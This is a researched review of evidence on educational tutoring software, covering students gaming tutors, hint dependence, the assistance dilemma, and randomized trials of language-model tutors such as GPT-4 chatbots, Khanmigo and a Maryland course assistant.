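Another approach is to show students displays of their own behavior. Walonoski (2005) worked on these in *Visual Feedback for Gaming Prevention in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, and a later version showed graphs to both the student and the teacher. Two studies of such graphs found less gaming, but neither measured whether students learned more. Students may have worked harder, or they may just have learned to keep the graph looking good.

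Baker's group tried a cartoon dog called Scooter, which looked pleased when students made an effort and upset when they gamed the tutor. Scooter also gave students who gamed extra exercises on the material they had skipped. *Adapting to When Students Game an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2006) reports less gaming with Scooter than without. Students who received many of the extra exercises also learned considerably more than gaming students usually do.

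The exercises may account for more of the benefit than the dog's expressions, since they made students practice what they had avoided. The test didn't measure the two effects separately, and it lasted only about a week. The 2008 paper warns that students might eventually find ways around systems like this one, because such systems don't address why students game. Another LearnLab project page says these systems have usually taken a lot of time to build and have been hard to scale up.

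Turning the lesson into a game initially looked promising. A 2021 study by Richey and colleagues found that students gamed less in a mathematics game than in an ordinary version of the same lessons, and that this difference accounted for all of the game's advantage in learning. Vanacore and colleagues then looked for similar benefits in a much larger trial.

That trial randomly assigned seventh graders in ten schools to four programs, and the analysis covers 1,976 of the students. One program was ordinary ASSISTments, which gave immediate feedback and a series of hints ending with the answer. A delayed version had the same problems, but students got one attempt at each and saw no hints or feedback until they had finished the set. The other two programs were algebra games. In From Here to There!, students drag symbols to turn one expression into another, and in DragonBox they isolate a box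 to free the dragon inside.

Vanacore and colleagues could observe how much students gamed ordinary ASSISTments only among those who used it. For the other students, they estimated how much each would have gamed it from test scores and other information collected beforehand, using the same method that Sales and Pane had applied to mastery. They could then compare students who were equally prone to gaming but had used different programs. The table gives each program's estimated effect on an algebra test, relative to ordinary ASSISTments.

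| Program | Average student (SD) | Student unusually prone to gaming (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed hints and feedback | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| From Here to There! | +0.01 | −0.07 |
| DragonBox | +0.08 | +0.12 |

The right-hand column describes a student about as prone to gaming as the top 5%. DragonBox seemed to help everyone by a similar amount. From Here to There! probably did more for students who rarely gamed, perhaps because its goals are more abstract and students have to work out how it scores them. The two games have a lot in common, so turning a lesson into a game isn't a dependable remedy.

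Delaying the help slightly harmed the average student. The estimated harm shrank for students more prone to gaming and disappeared near the top 5%, so only students beyond that point would have been better off with the delay. *The Effect of Assistance on Gamers* (Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues, 2024) had reached the same conclusion from the two ASSISTments groups alone. All these estimates are uncertain. The model gives a 90% probability that the delay was better for students prone to gaming than for others, and the trial lost many students during the pandemic.

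This evidence doesn't justify taking hints away from every student. Vanacore and colleagues suggest withholding them only while a student is gaming the tutor, but this trial didn't test that approach, and it might frustrate some students into giving up.

### How much of the harm comes from gaming itself?

The delayed version also helps show whether gaming causes the low scores that go with it. Students who used this version had no hints to click through and could not guess again. If gaming caused all of the low scores, students prone to gaming who used this version should have done about as well as their classmates.

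In ordinary ASSISTments, a student unusually prone to gaming scored about 0.51 SD lower than an average student with the same pre-test scores and background. In the delayed version, which took away the opportunity to game, the gap was still about 0.41 SD. By these estimates, removing that opportunity closed only about a fifth of the gap, although the margin of error ranges from none of it to nearly half.

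Gaming may account for more than a fifth of the gap, because the delay also removed help that students could have used well, and a student who only wanted to finish could still type in anything and move on. Still, much of the gap probably reflects differences that were there before students used the tutor, such as a habit of rushing or weaker mathematics than the pre-test picked up.

Heavy use of hints isn't clearly harmful either. *Problem-Solving Behavior and EdTech Effectiveness* (Sales, Vanacore and colleagues, 2024) used trial data to test whether students who struggled more got less out of the software. Its model sorted each problem a student worked on into one of two modes. In the struggling mode, students took longer, made more errors and asked for more hints. Among high-school students in the first year of the RAND trial, the benefit of Cognitive Tutor seemed larger for those who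 struggled more often, but in the ASSISTments data, the benefit seemed smaller for such students. Neither pattern was clear enough to rule out the opposite.

A cruder analysis of the RAND trial found smaller gains among students who needed more hints, so the question remains open. But gaming is usually fast, and the struggling mode was slow. A student who spends two minutes on a hint and then copies the answer may be learning from a worked example, while one who reaches the same answer in six seconds probably isn't. These two students would look the same in a count of hints or a record of finished problems.

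## Do tutors make learners dependent on help?

Tutors can slow learning when they give help too readily, but there is little evidence that students who have had a tutor are worse at working alone than students who never had one. The clearest warning comes from small experiments published in 1990. Adults who had learned programming with instant corrections made about twice as many errors the next day, when they worked without corrections, as adults who had received delayed corrections. The experiments didn't measure whether the difference lasted.

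### The assistance dilemma

A hint gets a stuck student moving again and can point her to the part of the problem that matters. If it shows the whole step, she can study it as a worked example. But she doesn't have to recall or work out any step that the tutor supplies, and much of learning consists of doing that. In 2007 Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven gave the name "assistance dilemma" to the problem of how a teacher or a program should balance giving information against withholding it.

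The problem is older than tutoring software. VanLehn (2007) describes a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton of young children learning to assemble a puzzle. Children learned most from people who gave them just enough information to make the next move. Three of the people teaching them mostly showed the child how the whole puzzle fitted together and then asked the child to do the same, an approach Wood and Middleton called "disastrous".

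LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* treats the question as part of a long dispute between supporters of direct instruction and supporters of discovery learning. It argues that neither side is right in general, because the best amount of help depends on the goal and on what the student already knows. That is sensible, but almost any result would fit it until someone specifies how much help suits which student.

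### What would count as dependence?

A student depends on help if she does worse without it than a comparable student who never had it, or if she is less willing to try without it. A drop in her performance when the help is switched off isn't enough to show dependence, because most people do worse then. Suppose she solves 90% of problems with hints and 70% without them. If a similar student who practiced without hints also solves 70%, the hints haven't harmed her ability to solve problems alone.

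To detect dependence, researchers need to randomly assign students to different amounts of help during practice, then test everyone without help. A student who does badly on her first day without hints may only need a few days to adjust, so researchers would have to test her again later to see whether she still does badly. Ordinary tests are also a poor measure of willingness to try, since everyone has to take them. Researchers could measure it by offering students hard problems that they are free to skip.

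A low score without help can also have more than one cause. The student may never have learned the skill because the tutor did the difficult part, or she may have learned it but not how to notice her own mistakes, because the tutor always pointed them out.

### Who should control the feedback?

The standard LISP tutor interrupted students at every error, deleted what they had typed and made them try again. In *The Effect of Feedback Control on Learning to Program*, Corbett and Anderson (1990) compared it with three versions that intervened less. One put errors in bold type but let the student continue. Another checked the code only when the student asked. The third gave no tutoring, but students could still run their programs to see whether they worked. In a programming class, 55 students each used one of the four versions for the first two lessons and then took a test on paper.

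Students with immediate correction averaged 55% on the test, compared with 75% with flagged errors, 75% with checking on demand and 70% with no tutor. The differences weren't statistically significant, and dropouts and absences had left the groups poorly matched. Corbett and Anderson therefore adjusted the scores for how students did on four later tests, taken when everyone was using the standard tutor. This narrowed the gap, and the differences were still not significant. But if the early corrections had done lasting damage, the later scores would have been lower too, and the adjustment would have hidden some of it.

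The untutored students found the exercises easiest and were the most confident that they had learned the material. Their confidence correlated only weakly with their test scores (0.24, not significant), while the correlation in the three tutored groups was between 0.5 and 0.6. The students without help were the poorest judges of what they knew here, even though one might expect constant help to give students an inflated idea of their own ability.

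Corbett and Anderson also published a longer comparison in 1991, covering five lessons. The three tutored groups averaged 55%, 55% and 58% on tests taken without the tutor, and the untutored group averaged 43%. Untutored students took about three times as long on the exercises as those with immediate correction, and still failed to solve a quarter of them. *Locus of feedback control in computer-based tutoring* (Corbett and Anderson, 2001) reports a similar pattern with a later programming tutor. Immediate correction was fastest, and the three tutored groups did equally well on tests.

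In the five-lesson result, students who had been given help scored higher on tests without help than students who had never had any, which is the opposite of what dependence would produce. This is probably because the help had led them to working solutions they could learn from. Students whose errors the tutor always caught also did about as well as those who had to ask for a check. However, these test scores measure how many problems a student solved, and may miss how much she struggled with them.

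### What happened when the corrections stopped

Schooler and Anderson (1990), in *The Disruptive Potential of Immediate Feedback*, recorded every error people made, including those they later fixed. They recruited adults with no LISP experience from the Carnegie Mellon community, about 30 for each of three experiments. On the first day, some got feedback as soon as they made an error, while others got it only after completing an expression. On the second day, everyone solved new problems without the tutor's feedback, though they could still see the result of running their code.

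They were testing the guidance hypothesis, an idea from research on physical skills. In a 1989 study of movement tasks, Schmidt and colleagues found that quick feedback led to better performance than delayed feedback during practice, but worse performance once the feedback stopped. They attributed this to quick feedback guiding the learner so well that she doesn't notice she needs other skills, such as detecting and correcting her own errors.

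| Results without feedback, day two | Immediate feedback on day one | Delayed feedback on day one |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: average errors | 21 | 23 |
| Experiment 1: errors people corrected themselves | 13% | 17% |
| Experiment 2: average errors | 45 | 22 |
| Experiment 2: errors people corrected themselves | 30% | 45% |
| Experiment 3: average errors | 34 | 18 |
| Experiment 3: errors people corrected themselves | 14% | 34% |

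The differences in errors were statistically significant in the second and third experiments. People given immediate feedback had finished the first day's problems sooner, but on the second day they took about 50% longer in the second experiment and about 30% longer in the third. In the third experiment, they also corrected a significantly smaller share of their own errors.

The first experiment found no such harm, perhaps because its "delayed" feedback came too soon. It appeared as soon as an expression was complete, which left people little time to check their work, and the editor made corrections tedious. During practice, the delayed group corrected only 7% of their own errors. In the second experiment, feedback came only after people pressed a key to submit the answer, the editor was easier to use, and the delayed group corrected 37%. The third experiment casts doubt on this explanation,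 because people trained with the first experiment's version of delayed feedback also did well in it. But some of its groups had only four people, so it can't settle the question.

One man's comments as he worked show how quick feedback can get in the way. He had to extract the second item from a list, which means removing the first item with a function called "tail" and then taking the first of what remains with "head". LISP runs the innermost function first, so he needed to type "head" before "tail". He had thought of both functions but typed "tail" first, and the tutor prompted him for "head". He typed it without knowing why and then lost track of his plan. When the tutor suggested "tail", the function he had started with, he said, "since it wants tail, I'll give it tail".

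He did stop at the end to work out why the answer was right, and he got similar problems right afterwards. Schooler and Anderson point out that he could easily have finished without working this out. They suggest that feedback competes for working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. By the time he had dealt with the message, he had forgotten what he was trying to do.

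People with delayed feedback had more practice using the editor to change their code, which could explain part of the difference on the second day. Schooler and Anderson checked this by looking only at the first step of each solution, where editing matters less. People who'd had delayed feedback took longer on that step, which suggests they planned more. They also made somewhat fewer errors, but that difference was not significant.

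Everyone in these experiments had learned with feedback, so the experiments show that some ways of giving help leave people more reliant on it than others, but not that a tutor leaves people worse off than no tutor would. They may also be compatible with Corbett and Anderson's results, because someone who has never had to check her own work may still reach the right answer through more trial and error, which a test that scores only answers would miss. Designers of some later tutors responded by letting errors stand for a while so that students could find them.

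### Do hints add anything to a mark of right or wrong?

Most tutors both mark answers and offer hints, so comparing a tutor with no feedback tests the two together. Sales and Pane describe a 2011 experiment by Ravi Singh and colleagues that compared a version of ASSISTments with hints and immediate error messages to a version with no feedback. Students who got feedback gained more on a later test, but the experiment couldn't show whether the hints or the error messages were responsible.

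Much of the benefit seems to come just from telling students whether their answers are right. ASSISTments' *Web-Based Homework Provides New Opportunity for Students and Teachers* reports that students learned more from homework on the computer than from traditional homework, even with the hints switched off. A student project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, *The Effectiveness of Hints in ASSISTments*, compared hints with immediate right-or-wrong feedback. Students improved with both, and neither was significantly better, but hints took more time, especially on easier problems.

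These results give little reason to think that hints either harm the average student or help much. In the trial by Vanacore and colleagues, delaying all help until the end of a problem set slightly lowered the average student's test score. But that version also delayed the marking, so the lower score may have had nothing to do with hints.

The content of a hint matters too. According to Sales and Pane, a 2012 analysis by Goldin and colleagues found that, on average, students did worse later in the tutor after asking for either of the first two hints on a problem, but better after asking for the final hint. The general advice in early hints may be too vague for a student who is stuck, while the final hint gives her a worked example. But students chose when to ask, and statistical adjustment may not have removed the differences between those who stopped at the first hint and those who went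 on. A 2008 study by Beck and colleagues got conflicting answers about whether hints help, depending on how they adjusted for such differences.

Jean McKendree's experiments with the geometry tutor are better evidence that wording matters. In the first experiment, explanations of errors helped students get through the problems faster but produced no lasting benefit. She then rewrote the messages to fit each problem more closely. In the second experiment, published in 1990, students who got explanations also did better on the final test.

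### Withdrawing help as skill grows

If beginners need more help than experienced students, a tutor could start with a lot and gradually take it away. With worked examples, this is called fading. The student first studies a complete solution, then one with a step missing for her to fill in, then one with more steps missing, until she is solving whole problems.

Ron Salden, Vincent Aleven and colleagues tested this in 2010 with a geometry tutor, once in a laboratory and once in a classroom. They compared the ordinary tutor, in which students solved every problem, with two versions that began with worked examples. One removed the worked steps on a fixed schedule, and the other removed each kind of step once the student's explanations showed that she understood it. Students learned most with the adaptive version and second most with the fixed schedule.

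Students who were given more of the solution at the start learned more than those who had to produce every step from the beginning. In other experiments that mixed worked examples into tutored practice, students learned about as much in less time. Seeing complete answers is therefore not harmful in itself, provided that students later have to produce the steps themselves. But if a tutor keeps the bottom-out hint available all year, it is up to the student to stop using it.

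### Hints in the RAND trial

Most of these experiments lasted hours or weeks, but the RAND trial of Cognitive Tutor recorded hint use for a full year and ended with an algebra exam. Sales and Pane used data from the second year in high schools, with 2,108 students who had the tutor and 2,918 in control schools, to examine whether hints had helped or hurt. Their three methods gave results that seem to conflict.

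Sales and Pane first measured how readily each student asked for help. A simple count of requests would mostly have shown who was bad at algebra, so they looked only at problems on which the student asked for a hint or made an error, and calculated the share on which she asked for a hint. A student who asked for hints on 30 problems and made errors without asking on 20 others would score 30/50, or 0.6. That was about the cutoff for the top 30% of students, whom they classified as frequent users.

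The first method, matching, compared frequent users with other students in the same school who had similar pretest scores and backgrounds. Sales and Pane averaged the results in three ways, each weighting the sets of matched students differently. In all three, frequent users scored lower on the exam.

The second method, mediation analysis, split the effect of the whole course into the part that came from frequent use of hints and the part that came from everything else. Frequent users made up 30% of the tutor students and seemed to lose 0.14 SD each, so the hint part, averaged over all tutor students, was a loss of 0.3 × 0.14, or about 0.04 SD.

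| Estimate | Effect on exam (SD) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, weighted for precision | −0.18 | −0.25 to −0.10 |
| Matching, average for all tutor students | −0.12 | −0.23 to −0.02 |
| Matching, average for frequent users | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.03 |
| Mediation, through frequent use of hints | −0.04 | −0.07 to −0.01 |
| Mediation, through everything else | +0.18 | −0.03 to +0.39 |

If the matching captured every important difference between students, these estimates imply that the course worked in spite of its hints. But students who ask for more hints may be slower to pick up algebra in ways that a pretest doesn't show. Sales and Pane calculated that a hidden difference as important as the pretest could explain the whole result. One as important as ethnicity, their second most important variable, could explain the other two estimates but not the −0.18.

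The mediation analysis compares heavy hint use with lighter use, so it also doesn't show what would happen if a school switched hints off. Only five tutor students never asked for a hint, and they barely used the software. The other "infrequent" users still asked for some.

The third method was principal stratification, which Sales and Pane had also used to study mastery. Students with a strong tendency to ask for hints scored lower than other students in both groups, but the gap was smaller with the tutor, so they seemed to gain more from the course. This pattern has a probability of 75% under the model, so the finding could easily be wrong.

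Sales and Pane suggest that both results could be true if asking for many hints lowers a student's score but the kind of student who asks for many gains more from the rest of the course, such as its lessons or practice problems. This is possible because matching estimates what the hints do, while principal stratification estimates which students the course helps. There may also be no conflict to explain, since the data are consistent with frequent requesters gaining the same as everyone else or a little less.

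Principal stratification is more relevant to dependence because it compares hint users with similar students who never had the tutor. If the tutor had made its heaviest users dependent, they should have gained less than other students, or even lost ground. The estimate suggests that they gained more. Even at the low end of its 95% interval, a student with a 73% chance of asking for a hint on a difficult problem would gain only 0.06 SD less than one with a 50% chance.

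This is weak reassurance, because the method relies on a complicated model that nobody can fully check. Sales, Vanacore and Ottmar (2022), in *GEEPERs*, warn that models like this can give badly biased estimates even when correctly specified. The cruder 2015 analysis of the trial also suggested the opposite.

### Students who don't ask

Some students have the opposite problem and avoid help when they need it. In the 1990 comparison of LISP tutors, only three of the 11 students who could ask the tutor to check their code ever did so. In 90% of exercises in the five-lesson version, students with that option wrote a full draft before asking for any feedback. Waiting may be good practice in working alone, but students can also lose a lot of time to an early mistake.

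The RAND records suggest that students often held back from asking for hints over a whole year too. About 70% of students asked for hints on no more than 60% of the problems that gave them trouble. On the rest, they made at least one error and never asked for one. Many of those errors were probably slips that students could fix themselves, so these figures overstate how often students needed a hint but didn't ask for one.

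Students may ask for too much help on one problem and too little on another. LearnLab's *Help abuse* cites a 2006 study in which students misused hints on 36% of their actions in a geometry unit, or 14% if a burst of rapid requests counts as one request. Researchers wondered whether they could teach students to judge when to ask for a hint.

Ido Roll, Vincent Aleven and colleagues built the Help Tutor to do this. It ran alongside an ordinary geometry tutor and compared each student's actions with a model of sensible help-seeking. Under this model, a student should try a step first if she probably knows the skill. If she probably doesn't, or has made an error she can't explain, she should ask for a hint and take the time to read it. When a student departed from the model, the Help Tutor sent her a message, for example suggesting that she slow down and read the hint.

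Roll and colleagues reported two classroom studies in 2011, with 58 and 67 students. In both, students sought help more sensibly while the Help Tutor was on. The second study added lessons on seeking help and exercises in which students judged their own ability. Students in that study kept their better habits on new geometry topics in the month after the extra support ended.

But they didn't learn more geometry than students who had used the ordinary tutor. The researchers could see this gap only because they measured help-seeking and geometry separately, as they did in other experiments reviewed in *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems* by Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues. If hints teach little more than marking answers right or wrong, as the ASSISTments comparison suggests, using them better can't raise scores much. The model of good help-seeking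 may also be wrong in places, or a few weeks may be too short for better habits to improve learning.

### Does reliance on help last?

The Help Tutor study followed students for a month to measure habits that the researchers wanted them to keep. None of the LISP experiments followed people for that long to see whether a bad habit wore off. Schooler and Anderson tested their participants the next day, and those who made twice as many errors then might have caught up after a week of finding their own mistakes.

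Test results from the larger trials are evidence against lasting harm to the average student. In North Carolina, students from schools assigned to ASSISTments were still slightly ahead on a state exam a year later, although some may have kept using the program.

Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning students to a year of practice with or without hints, then having them all work unaided for a month. They could count the errors students caught themselves and measure how long students kept trying difficult problems they were free to skip.

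## Do language-model tutors build skill or replace it?

Language-model tutors have done both. In the best-known trial, high-school students who practiced with an ordinary chatbot did much better than their classmates while they had it, but worse on a later test without it. A version that withheld answers neither lowered nor raised test scores. In later trials, purpose-built tutors produced large gains in short programs and small gains in ordinary American schools, where most students rarely talked to them.

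A language-model tutor writes its help in reply to whatever the student types, while an older tutor picks from hints that its developers wrote in advance. The language-model tutor can therefore explain an error that nobody foresaw, but it can also solve the whole problem for a student who asks, as an answer-giving assistant does. A guarded tutor runs on the same kind of model, but its designers have instructed it to give hints and ask questions without revealing the answer.

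### The Turkish trial

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) tested both designs on nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. The sessions covered about 15% of the mathematics curriculum in each of three grades. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practiced problems on it and then took a test on the same material without help.

The groups differed only in how they practiced. One group had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. Another had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had input from teachers and was instructed to guide students with hints. The control group had only traditional resources such as the textbook, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

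| Group | Practice score, with help | Test score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base (answer-giving) | 48% above control | 17% below control |
| GPT Tutor (guarded) | 127% above control | About the same as control |

These are percentages of the control group's score. If the control students had averaged 30 points out of 100 both times, the GPT Base students would have scored about 44 in practice and 25 on the test. The GPT Tutor students would have scored 68 in practice and about 30 on the test.

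The GPT Base students did worse without help than comparable students who had never had it, which is clearer evidence of dependence than any experiment on older tutors had produced. The trial also shows that practice scores are a poor measure of learning, because the group with by far the best practice scores did no better on the test than students who had worked from a textbook.

Copying seems to explain most of the harm. PsyPost reports that the vast majority of GPT Base students just asked for the answer. GPT-4's answers were correct only 51% of the time, and students copied the wrong ones onto their practice sheets along with the right ones. Students following the reasoning would have caught at least some of those errors.

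But the wrong answers also make the result harder to interpret. The teachers' input made GPT Tutor both more accurate and less likely to give answers away, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the harm came from copying and how much from studying wrong solutions. Current models rarely get a high-school problem wrong. A student who copied from one would usually have a correct worked example, though she would have even less reason to check it.

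Students also judged their own learning poorly. Those who had used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less than the others, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the test than they had. In the 1990 comparison of LISP tutors, by contrast, students with help judged their own knowledge more accurately than students without it. If students can't tell that a chatbot is hurting their learning, they are unlikely to stop using it on their own.

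It is less clear why GPT Tutor produced no gain. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) suggests that students may have lost interest once they realized the tutor wouldn't give them the answers. But their practice scores were more than twice those of the control group, which fits poorly with a loss of interest. A likelier explanation is that the hints helped students complete steps they couldn't yet do alone.

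### Large gains from short programs

*AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better result from a physics course at Harvard. The researchers built a tutor for the course and compared it with active learning, in which students spend the class working on problems together. In the first week, half of the students took a lesson at home with the tutor while the other half had it in class. The next week the groups swapped. Students learned about twice as much from the AI lesson, measured by a test straight afterwards.

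Active learning is a demanding comparison because it usually beats lectures. Every student took one lesson each way, so differences between students can't explain the result. But the trial covered two lessons, each followed immediately by a test on the same material, and the reviews of older tutors found their largest effects in brief studies with tests like that. Harvard students taking physics also have unusually strong reasons to work through a lesson at home. And because the AI lesson replaced a class, its advantage may come partly from letting students go at their own pace, which earlier software also did.

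Some longer programs in West Africa still produced sizable gains. In 2025, the World Bank reported on a six-week after-school program in Nigeria in which secondary students practiced English with Microsoft Copilot, a general assistant that then ran on GPT-4. They scored 0.23 SD higher in English than students who hadn't been offered the program. The difference was 0.31 SD on a combined test that also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, but only the program group had lessons about AI.

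*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a similar result from Ghana. Students in 11 schools used Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, in two school sessions a week, and their scores grew by about 0.36 SD more than those of the comparison students.

The Nigerian students got extra lessons as well as an AI tutor, so any decent after-school program would probably have produced some of their gain. Mindspark, which uses no language model, had raised mathematics scores in Delhi by 0.37 SD under similar conditions. Copilot wasn't a guarded tutor either, but it evidently did no harm on average. Teachers supervised the sessions and set the tasks, so students had fewer chances to have Copilot do the work for them.

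### Khanmigo in remedial classes

Oreopoulos and Low ran what they believe is the longest trial of an AI tutor in public schools so far, in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The students attended 18 middle schools, were behind in mathematics, and already had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend that session on Khan Academy, where students could open the site's guarded tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. The other grades continued their usual sessions, which included other practice software in 14 of the 18 schools.

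Over the school years 2024–25 and 2025–26, the Khanmigo grades gained an average of 0.06 SD a year on the district's standardized test. The gain was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 in the second, when students practiced nearly twice as long. The two-year average is just short of statistical significance and includes students who had left the remedial sessions because their scores had improved. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that a student who stayed in the program throughout the second year gained 0.14 SD.

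No group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the trial didn't directly measure what the AI added. Oreopoulos and Low instead compare their result with a 2026 study of ordinary classrooms using Khan Academy, which estimated that each hour of practice raised scores by about 0.005 SD on average and 0.009 SD in the classrooms that used their time best. The Tennessee students practiced for 10.8 hours in the second year. At those rates, practice alone would have raised their scores by 0.05 to 0.09 SD, and the measured gain was 0.08 SD.

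This leaves little of the gain to attribute to Khanmigo, although the earlier study wasn't randomized and the comparison is too rough to rule out a small contribution from the tutor. The control grades' own software may also have shrunk the measured gain. The records of what students typed are stronger evidence that the tutor contributed little. Oreopoulos and Low had them for 563 students in the second year, and 96% had sent Khanmigo at least one message. But the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days she practiced, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake.

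| What students sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Bare answers to its questions | 39.4% |
| Clicks on suggested prompts | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low effort, such as "idk" or a demand for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task, such as asking for a joke | 9.3% |

The bare answers may not be a bad sign, because a tutor that keeps asking questions will get many short replies, and a student may have thought hard before typing "48". But only about one message in seven showed a student asking about the mathematics or explaining a step. Students who chatted more did no better on the test than others who had mastered as many skills, though nobody had randomly assigned students to chat.

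The mandatory sessions largely solved the 5 percent problem for practice, since students averaged half an hour a week on the site, but not for conversation. Khan Academy's leaders have said that Khanmigo was "a non-event" for most students, and in 2026 they redesigned it to start up by itself while students practice. That change came too late for this trial. An earlier, smaller change in January 2026 made the chat window open automatically but had no detectable effect on how often students wrote.

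### Help that starts after a mistake

In March 2026, Oreopoulos and colleagues tested a more proactive tutor in the same school district. More than 6,000 students in grades 6 to 8 spent one class period using NUMI, a practice program the researchers built for the study. Students began with a short video, which they could skip (some only after a minute), and then worked on problems that the program marked immediately. Half of the students saw a worked solution after each mistake. For the other half, a guarded AI tutor led them through the problem step by step after the first mistake, and the program then alternated between worked solutions and walkthroughs after later mistakes. These students could also press a button for help with the first step, which gave them two possible approaches to choose between.

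This trial isolates the AI's effect better than the Khanmigo trial does, because both groups had the same videos, problems and marking. It is also a demanding test, since worked solutions are a good way to learn.

The researchers separately randomized a mastery rule. Half of the students in each group had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, and the rest could move on more freely. The idea was that a student who must solve the next problem alone has a reason to understand the help she has just received.

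The mastery rule greatly increased practice but had no detectable effect on learning. Among students without the AI tutor, it led them to complete 4.6 more questions in the first exercise and raised the share who answered three in a row correctly by 29 percentage points. On a short test a week later, students with the rule did no better than those without it. Three in a row is a weak standard when students can keep trying. A student who gets each question right half the time has about an even chance of a streak of three in her first ten questions. Knowledge tracing, which also counts wrong answers, is harder to pass by luck.

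Among students with the mastery rule, the AI tutor made the next answer after an error 8.5 percentage points more likely to be right, and students needed about one fewer attempt to get back to a correct answer. But doing so took nearly three minutes longer, so students with the tutor reached fewer of the later problems before class ended.

A week later, 40.2% of these students correctly answered a new question of the type they had practiced first, compared with 37.0% of those who had the mastery rule and worked solutions. The two groups did equally well on a matching question from a topic they hadn't practiced, so the AI group wasn't simply better at mathematics. The three-point difference is small, but it is nearly as large as the benefit of practice itself, which improved results on the practiced type of question by about four points for students with neither the AI nor the rule.

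The difference has a p-value of .065 and comes from a single question, one of several outcomes the researchers examined, so it could be due to chance. Without the mastery rule, the AI tutor made practically no difference to test results. Oreopoulos was also cautious, saying in FutureEd's *From the Field* that the trial offers "at least some hints" of a benefit over no AI at all.

### Lower grades at Maryland

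In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in the fall of 2025. They randomly assigned half of the instructors to add the university's own assistant to their course pages. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor selected. Compared with students in other sections of the same course, those with access got final grades 0.37 SD lower. They also took part much less in online activities such as quizzes and discussions (0.90 SD less).

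A later version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance and Engagement*, adds to its abstract that the loss across all courses was 0.29 SD and not statistically significant at the usual threshold. In both comparisons, students whose parents hadn't been to college lost more than twice as much as other students.

If these figures are right, the assistant harmed students more than most educational programs help them. But in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026), education professor Brendan Bartanen notes that only about 15% of the students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40% of those used it for only one session. Most of the use was in one or two science courses.

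If the assistant affected only the 15% of students who used it, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 SD on average to lower the overall average by 0.37 SD. A drop that large would move a typical student to the bottom 1% of the class, in many cases after one conversation. So either access harmed students who never opened the assistant, or something else lowered the grades.

One possible explanation is that some instructors grade more harshly than others. Random assignment evens this out in a trial with many instructors, but this one had only 30, and the comparison within courses used fewer. If instructors' average grades ordinarily differ with an SD of 0.4 on this scale, a comparison of 15 instructors with 15 others would have a margin of error of about 0.3 SD, however many students they taught. The measure of participation has the same weakness, since an instructor who sets fewer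 online quizzes gives students less to take part in.

The assistant could have harmed students even if they didn't use it. Liu and colleagues write that readers have to consider the wider AI environment, and students at Maryland could use ChatGPT and other private tools whichever section they were in. Offering an official assistant might have led students to think that using AI for coursework was acceptable, and so encouraged them to use those tools, where the university couldn't see it. Instructors who were told that students had an assistant might also have put less into the course page. The trial didn't measure either possibility well enough to confirm it.

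The assistant also did little tutoring. Instructors could switch it to a mode that guides students toward an answer, but only two had it on at the end of the term. According to Liu and colleagues, about 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. They say their findings apply to the assistant as Maryland set it up and don't show what a more carefully guided tutor would do.

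No one seems to have published a reply to Bartanen so far, but Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost and one of the paper's authors, had expressed similar doubts before Bartanen wrote. She told Inside Higher Ed, "We don't have clear findings from the study" (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*). The university had planned to offer the assistant to all 40,000 students but is holding off. Liu told Barshay that he wanted the study released together with his more favorable study of the Goblins tutor, to show that AI in education is neither all good nor all bad.

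Results from two other university trials make a large general harm seem less likely. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning*, presented in April 2026, found that a similar assistant based on course materials made no significant difference in an introductory marketing course. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) found that students with an AI tutor scored 0.23 SD higher on a test than students with only a textbook. The Maryland trial is good evidence that students may ignore an assistant their university provides, but it does little to show that using one lowers grades.

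### Why the results differ

The trials compared different things over very different periods.

| Trial | Length of program | What the comparison group had | When the test came | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, answer-giving | A few class sessions | Textbook | Same session | 17% lower |
| Turkey, guarded | A few class sessions | Textbook | Same session | No clear difference |
| Harvard | One lesson each way | Active-learning class | Straight after the lesson | About twice the learning |
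| Nigeria | Six weeks | No extra lessons | End of program | +0.23 SD in English |
| Khanmigo | Two school years | Usual remedial class, often with software | End of each term | +0.06 SD a year |
| NUMI, with mastery rule | One class period | Same program with worked solutions | One week later | +3 percentage points |
| Maryland | One semester | Same course without the assistant | Final grades | −0.37 SD, in doubt |

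The comparison group explains much of the difference in results. A tutor that adds lessons where there were none, as in Nigeria, has more room to help than one that replaces a worked solution. Older tutors show the same pattern. Khanmigo's effect of 0.06 SD is below the 0.1 to 0.2 SD that a school could expect from an older tutor, although the estimate for students who stayed in the program is within that range. Nobody has yet shown that adding a language model makes a tutor better than the older kind over a school year.

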